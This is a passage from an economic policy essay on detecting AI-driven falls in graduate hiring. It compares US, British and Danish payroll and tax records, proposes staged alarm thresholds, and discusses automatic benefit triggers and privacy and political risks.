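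Those 12 indicators test for a change far more extreme than a bad job market for graduates. One of the three that show mild evidence of it is the share of business equipment made up of computers and similar hardware, which has only returned to its early-2000s level. Firms could halve their graduate recruitment without changing that share.

The Canaries Dashboard is closer to what policymakers need. It covers about 25,000 firms that have used ADP continuously for five years, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab moves that five-year window forward each month. The July 2026 release shows why an alarm needs a comparison group. Over the previous year, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 5.4% among women aged 22 to 25 and by 3.1% among men the same age. In the least exposed fifth, it fell by 3.6% among young women and rose by 1.1% among young men. The gap between the most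 and least exposed jobs was therefore 1.8 points for women and 4.2 points for men, so an alarm based only on exposed jobs would have wrongly singled out women.

The Lab describes the dashboard as a measure of correlation. When its economists apply their fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they think something other than AI probably caused the earlier part of the decline.

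The Budget Lab at Yale keeps updating its comparison of the mix of occupations. A follow-up by its researchers Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn, which the Stanford lab summarises, allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and again found no link between AI exposure and total employment. This work helps check claims of mass job loss, but the household survey it relies on is too small to follow graduates closely.

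The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago combines official figures with private data from ADP, Indeed, Lightcast and others to forecast the next unemployment rate. Its first release gave a 71% chance that the September 2025 rate would be within 0.1 percentage points of August's 4.3%, according to GlobeSt (2025). The forecast helps track the national rate, but that rate would barely move if employers stopped hiring only beginners.

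### The Federal Reserve's task forces

On 9 July 2026 the Federal Reserve named 15 people to lead five task forces reviewing how it works. The data task force is meant to improve the "quality and timeliness" of the economic signals behind interest rate decisions (Federal Reserve, *Data Sources*, 2026). Its leaders are Harvard economist Raj Chetty, who is known for tracking the economy with private real-time data; former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon; and University of Chicago economist Kevin Murphy.

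Warsh argues that official surveys are old-fashioned and have low response rates, whereas company chief executives work with real-time information that needs little revision. Axios' *A different way to view the Fed* (2026) takes a similar view and calls the task force the most interesting thing to watch at the Fed in the long run. But the comparison with chief executives overstates the case for private data, because an executive needs to know about only one company, while national statistics must also cover rivals that closed, firms that opened last month and people nobody hired.

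The better argument is for using both private and official data. *Private Canaries*, a study presented at a monetary policy conference in March, found that combining them would better guide the Fed (Kitco, *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed*, 2026). Three of the five economists who presented it work for ADP, Vanguard and J.P. Morgan (Philadelphia Fed, 2026), and the companies that supplied the data gain if the Fed relies on it. The Fed's own experience also supports the finding. In *Panel Discussion on the Value of Private-Sector Data*, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly (2026) showed that officials used ADP and Indeed figures to fill the gap when the 2025 government shutdown stopped official collection.

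A companion task force covers AI, productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as the investor Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. All three have ties to companies that build AI or invest in it. They know the technology well, but the public may reasonably doubt a reassuring report from them. The group held a conference on 16 November 2026 but had still not settled how widely AI would change employment, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

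Warsh hoped to receive recommendations by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026) reports that the most consequential ones would probably need his colleagues' approval. The Fed has no power over unemployment benefits or training, so Congress, the Department of Labor and the states would also need access to any data it acquires.

Most other government efforts are still plans. The Department of Labor has announced an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would work with the statistical agencies to publish regular analysis of AI adoption, displaced jobs and wages. Two bipartisan bills, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require new federal data collection, according to Equitable Growth.

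### What American records leave out

Every quarter, US employers send their state a list of employees and what each one earned. The Census Bureau combines these wage records to follow people from job to job. The underlying files are available after four to six months, and the published hiring figures take longer. The records identify the employer's industry but usually leave out the worker's occupation and hours. If a bank replaces ten junior analysts with ten security guards on the same pay, the records show no change in the bank's headcount or total pay.

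A growing number of states now also ask employers for job titles, hours or work locations. Extending this to every state would be the most valuable reform, because officials could then repeat the ADP comparison for nearly all employees. However, titles such as "Associate II" give little information about the work, and even ADP's records lack many titles. Hours are also least informative for salaried office staff, who are the most exposed to AI, because many employers record a standard week for them.

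The Census Bureau also does not routinely link its fortnightly BTOS, which asks firms about AI use, to the wage records. Its longer Annual Business Survey has changed its AI questions from one round to the next, which makes it hard to follow a single firm over time. BTOS alone could supply a large sample, since about 120,000 firms respond each year. At the October 2026 adoption rate of roughly 24%, some 29,000 of them would be AI users. If the records were linked, analysts could compare how many young people those firms and the other 91,000 hired.

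Private payroll data could fill part of the gap, but only while the company that holds it agrees to share it. The Canaries Dashboard depends on Stanford's partnership with ADP. ADP had shared payroll data with the Federal Reserve for years but stopped in 2025, soon after a Fed governor cited the figures in a speech. ADP later began publishing weekly job estimates, but these do not break jobs down by age and occupation. A contract requiring long notice before the company ends access would protect a public warning system better than relying on the company's goodwill.

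### Britain's monthly count and Denmark's registers

British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority, HMRC, on or before every payday. HMRC and the Office for National Statistics use these reports to count people on payrolls. They publish a first estimate around the middle of the following month and break the count down by age, region and industry. The count has become more important because low response rates have damaged the official household survey, which produces the unemployment rate. Morning Consult, which sells rival surveys, claims that people have lost virtually all trust in that rate.

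Here too, the first estimate is less reliable because it uses incomplete returns. In June 2025 the agencies estimated that payrolls had fallen by 109,000 in May, and a month later they revised the fall to 25,000. The records also don't include workers' occupations. HMRC consulted employers in 2022 about collecting this information and decided against it.

Denmark's registers are much more detailed. Statistics Denmark can link each employee's monthly pay, hours and occupation to that person's education and employer, because public bodies use the same identification number for each resident. But the registers don't record who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard had to run a separate survey to find out.

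| | United States | United Kingdom | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage reports | Quarterly | Every payday | Monthly |
| Age | Yes, after linking | Yes | Yes |
| Occupation | In some states | No | Yes |
| Hours | In some states | Broad bands | Yes |
| AI use by employer | Fortnightly survey, not routinely linked | Not routinely linked | Linked for one survey in 2024 |

Unlike Denmark, the United States already has a large official survey that asks firms about AI every two weeks. If every state added job titles to its wage records and the Census Bureau linked those records to the survey, the American system could identify AI's effects better than the Danish or British systems, though its results would come several months later than Britain's payroll counts.

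### A three-stage design

Survey and job posting data arrive first, so they can prompt analysts to look more closely. Analysts can then use payroll records to test whether young people are doing worse in the job market, and tax records to confirm whether this is happening across the economy and at firms that use AI. The thresholds below are illustrative and based on evidence from the past four years.

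| Stage | Measure | Trigger | Likely false alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postings and surveys | Junior postings in exposed occupations, against other occupations that are as easy to do from home; share of AI-using firms that hire fewer people | A 10% relative fall for three months in data from two providers, or a rise of 5 points in the survey share | Interest rate rises; reclassified listings; new survey wording | Request payroll breakdowns; test state benefit systems |
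| Payroll records | Jobs and hires of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, against other occupations and older workers | Gap widens by 5 points within six months | An ordinary slump; a change in the payroll company's clients | Fund job-search help and paid traineeships for one year; draft benefit legislation |
| Tax records | Hires of young workers in exposed industries; hires at AI users against similar firms | Gap beyond its normal range, and larger at AI users | A recession; AI users that differ from other firms | Multi-year retraining; lasting changes to benefits |

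The payroll threshold is based on the recent trend. The Canaries Dashboard goes back only five years, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed firms present in ADP's records since 2018. In that sample, young workers in exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by about 5 points a year from mid-2020 to mid-2026. An alarm set at that pace would have sounded almost continuously, even before ChatGPT's release. A threshold of 5 points in six months is twice that pace.

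For tax records, Meng and Chen's comparisons suggest that the gap normally stays within about 8% in either direction outside recessions. In late 2025 it was about 16%, large enough to trigger a warning on size alone. But recessions have produced gaps just as large, and no US agency can yet compare firms that use AI with those that don't, which is the test that would point to a cause.

The stages help only if they can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is about to reduce hiring sharply. Postings would raise an alarm in 80% of such cases, and in 30% of cases without an AI shock. After an alarm:

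chance that the shock is real = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 23%

Suppose payroll records, like job postings, catch 80% of real shocks, and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If the two sources' errors are independent, alarms in both raise the chance that a shock is real to 70%. But rising interest rates could reduce both postings and payrolls, causing false alarms in both. If half of the false alarms in postings also appear in payroll records, the chance rises only to 32%. A system that requires both alarms would also catch only 64% of real shocks (0.80 × 0.80) if the two sources miss shocks independently.

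A government should act when the chance that the shock is real exceeds the cost of the response divided by its benefit in a real shock. Job-search help that costs $100 million and would be worth $500 million in a real shock is justified when that chance is above 20%, so an alarm from job postings alone would be enough. A retraining programme that costs half of what it would be worth needs a chance above 50%. Two alarms with a common cause would not be enough to justify retraining, so the last stage compares employers that use AI with employers that do not.

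### A hiring freeze that starts in January 2027

Suppose that from January 2027 employers hire 25% fewer people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations, about the reduction that Hosseini and Lichtinger's figures imply for firms that adopted AI. Nobody is laid off. For every 100 young workers in these jobs, 5 normally join each month and 5 leave or turn 26. Now only 3.75 join, while 5% of those remaining still go. The number of young workers after t months is:

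100 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.95ᵗ)

That gives 96 at the end of March, 93 at the end of June and 89 at the end of December. The dates below depend on agencies keeping their recent schedules.

| Source | First shows January 2027 | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit claims | Mid-January | No change, since nobody is laid off |
| Online postings | Already falling in December 2026 | Fewer junior advertisements in exposed occupations |
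| Official jobs report | Early February | Nothing distinguishable from noise |
| BTOS | 11 February | Almost no change in firms' total employment |
| ADP weekly job estimate | Late February | Total private jobs only |
| Official job openings survey | Early March | Fewer hires, perhaps, but no age or occupation |
| ADP records by age and occupation | March | A fall in young recruits, then a widening gap |
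| New York Fed AI survey | After August | More firms hiring fewer people because of AI |
| Tax-based job count (QCEW) | Around the end of August | Jobs by industry, without age |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | About December | Fewer young recruits in exposed industries |

The posting alarm would sound in early March, once the fall had lasted three months. The payroll alarm would take longer because the existing trend widens the gap by about 2.5 points every six months, so the freeze has to add another 2.5. It would add 2.4 points by the end of February and 3.6 by the end of March. When the Canaries Dashboard launched in June 2026, its data ended in April, so the March figures would probably appear in May 2027. A measure of hires instead of jobs could react two months sooner, but monthly hiring figures for one age group are volatile.

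Most American students graduate in May or June, so a payroll alarm in May would reach officials just as the class of 2027 started looking for work. Job-search help could still reach those graduates if Congress had already approved money to be released when the alarm came. The tax records in December would come too late for them, but in time to plan for the class of 2028.

Britain's system would publish the January total in mid-February, broken down by age but not by occupation. Policymakers could not tell whether a fall among under-25s came from cafés and shops or from software firms. Denmark could tell them apart, but would need a new survey to find out whether employers using AI had cut hiring more.

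The national unemployment rate would give policymakers almost no warning. In the ADP sample, young workers in exposed occupations hold about 4% of all jobs, so losing 11.5% of those jobs by December would lower total employment by about 0.5%. Even if everyone who would have held those jobs were looking for work, unemployment would rise only from 4%, its level in November 2026, to about 4.5%. The actual increase would be smaller, because some would take other jobs or stay in education, and because ADP's clients have more exposed workers than the average employer.

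### Automatic triggers and judgement

Automatic triggers avoid the wait for Congress. Extended Benefits, a US programme that began in 1970, adds weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's labour market weakens. Under its standard rule, the share of insured workers drawing benefits has to average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Anthropic notes in its framework that the programme's triggers can act late and unevenly, and suggests an automatic extension that would apply uniformly across states. Young people who were never hired do not draw benefits, so they do not count towards the standard rule's threshold.

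Anthropic ties wider policies to the national unemployment rate because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. The rate was 4.3% when the framework came out, according to Fortune (2026).

- **Around 5% unemployment:** investment accounts that give people a financial stake in AI's gains, wage insurance for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, easier entry to licensed occupations and training grants.
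- **Around 10%:** longer unemployment benefits, support for workers in the worst-hit industries and monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits.
- **"Unprecedented" unemployment:** lasting replacement of income, perhaps through a basic income or a public investment fund, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out.

The 5% unemployment tier is barely a trigger, because Anthropic thinks many of its measures make sense in almost any scenario and the accounts need to start before any disruption is visible. The 10% tier is much harder to reach. US unemployment has been that high only three times since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, late 2009 and spring 2020. A rise from 4% to 10% would put about ten million more people out of work.

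The monthly payments in the 10% tier would also cover people who cannot find a first job after a documented search, such as the graduates in the January 2027 example. A hiring freeze would hurt this group most, but it could last for years without bringing the national unemployment rate anywhere near 10%. In the scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, unemployment likewise stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, and policymakers should add a payroll measure for young workers.

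The unemployment rate doesn't show why people lost their jobs. A financial crisis unrelated to AI could raise it to 10%, as happened in 2009. That doesn't matter for benefits, because a laid-off worker needs to pay rent whether the cause was AI or a bank failure. But Anthropic has proposed that, at that level of disruption, government should manage how fast firms displace workers with AI, which would do little about a recession that began in the housing market.

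Automatic triggers suit help that people need whether or not AI caused their hardship, and they should respond to conditions in a state or age group as well as to the national rate. Retraining people out of particular occupations, or regulating AI, requires officials to judge whether AI is the cause. They could still limit their discretion by publishing the measures and thresholds beforehand. Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists who measured observed exposure, similarly expect analysis planned before large effects appear to be more reliable than explanations found afterwards.

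An automatic rule can also be wrong. The economist Claudia Sahm designed the Sahm rule to release payments to households at the start of a recession. The rule is triggered when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. If Congress had adopted it, the government would have sent out payments in 2024 because of a false alarm. Smaller payments that stop when the measure recovers would reduce the cost of that mistake.

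### Cost, privacy, political pressure and false alarms

Adding job titles and hours to wage records would be extra work for employers, especially small firms without payroll software. Exempting firms with fewer than 50 employees could remove most of the burden, and the records would still cover nearly three-quarters of employees. The exemption would leave out many start-ups, which may be where AI creates jobs, but a rotating sample of small firms could partly make up for that.

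Privacy is a more serious concern, because a record that combines employer, occupation, age and pay can identify a person even without a name. In Denmark, researchers work with records without names on the statistics office's own servers, and they can take out only aggregate results. The US Census Bureau has similar secure facilities, and the law allows it to use individual answers only for statistics. Linking the records inside government would also let analysts identify which employers use AI, which they cannot do with ADP's anonymised records.

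That solution depends on trust in the statistical agencies, which have had a difficult two years. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) recounts that President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a third of the bureau's senior leadership left, and a shutdown interrupted its data collection. Linking billions of dollars to a single statistic would give politicians more reason to interfere with it. Equitable Growth's *An economic statistical agenda for the next presidential administration and U.S. Congress* (2026) calls on the administration and Congress to rescue the statistical system.

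As a safeguard, a warning system could also require a public and a private data producer to show the same change. Money and Banking, an economics blog, advises the Fed's data task force to buy private data partly as a backup, because private sources stayed available during the government shutdown. Private sources can cover a gap of a few months, but they drift without official figures to correct them, as employment in ADP's fixed set of firms did after 2022.

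Who runs the system matters too. Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI through the economy and flag early signals, and compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers. That council works for the president, who has a lot to lose politically from bad news about jobs. A unit that reports to Congress, as the Congressional Budget Office does, would be harder for a president to silence.

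The last objection is that false alarms waste money and could do harm. If officials had treated the 2022 fall in job postings for programmers as proof that AI was replacing them, they might have steered students away from a field whose slump was mostly due to high interest rates and earlier over-hiring. That harm would have come from the choice of response, and some responses are useful even when the alarm is false. Faster benefit systems help in any recession, and a year of job-search help does graduates some good even if AI didn't cause their difficulty.

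Waiting for certainty also does harm, as the slow recognition of the damage from Chinese imports showed. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is persuasive for help that governments can withdraw. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing university courses or restricting a technology, officials should wait for evidence from employers that use AI. American agencies could start collecting that evidence now by linking two sets of records that the Census Bureau already holds.
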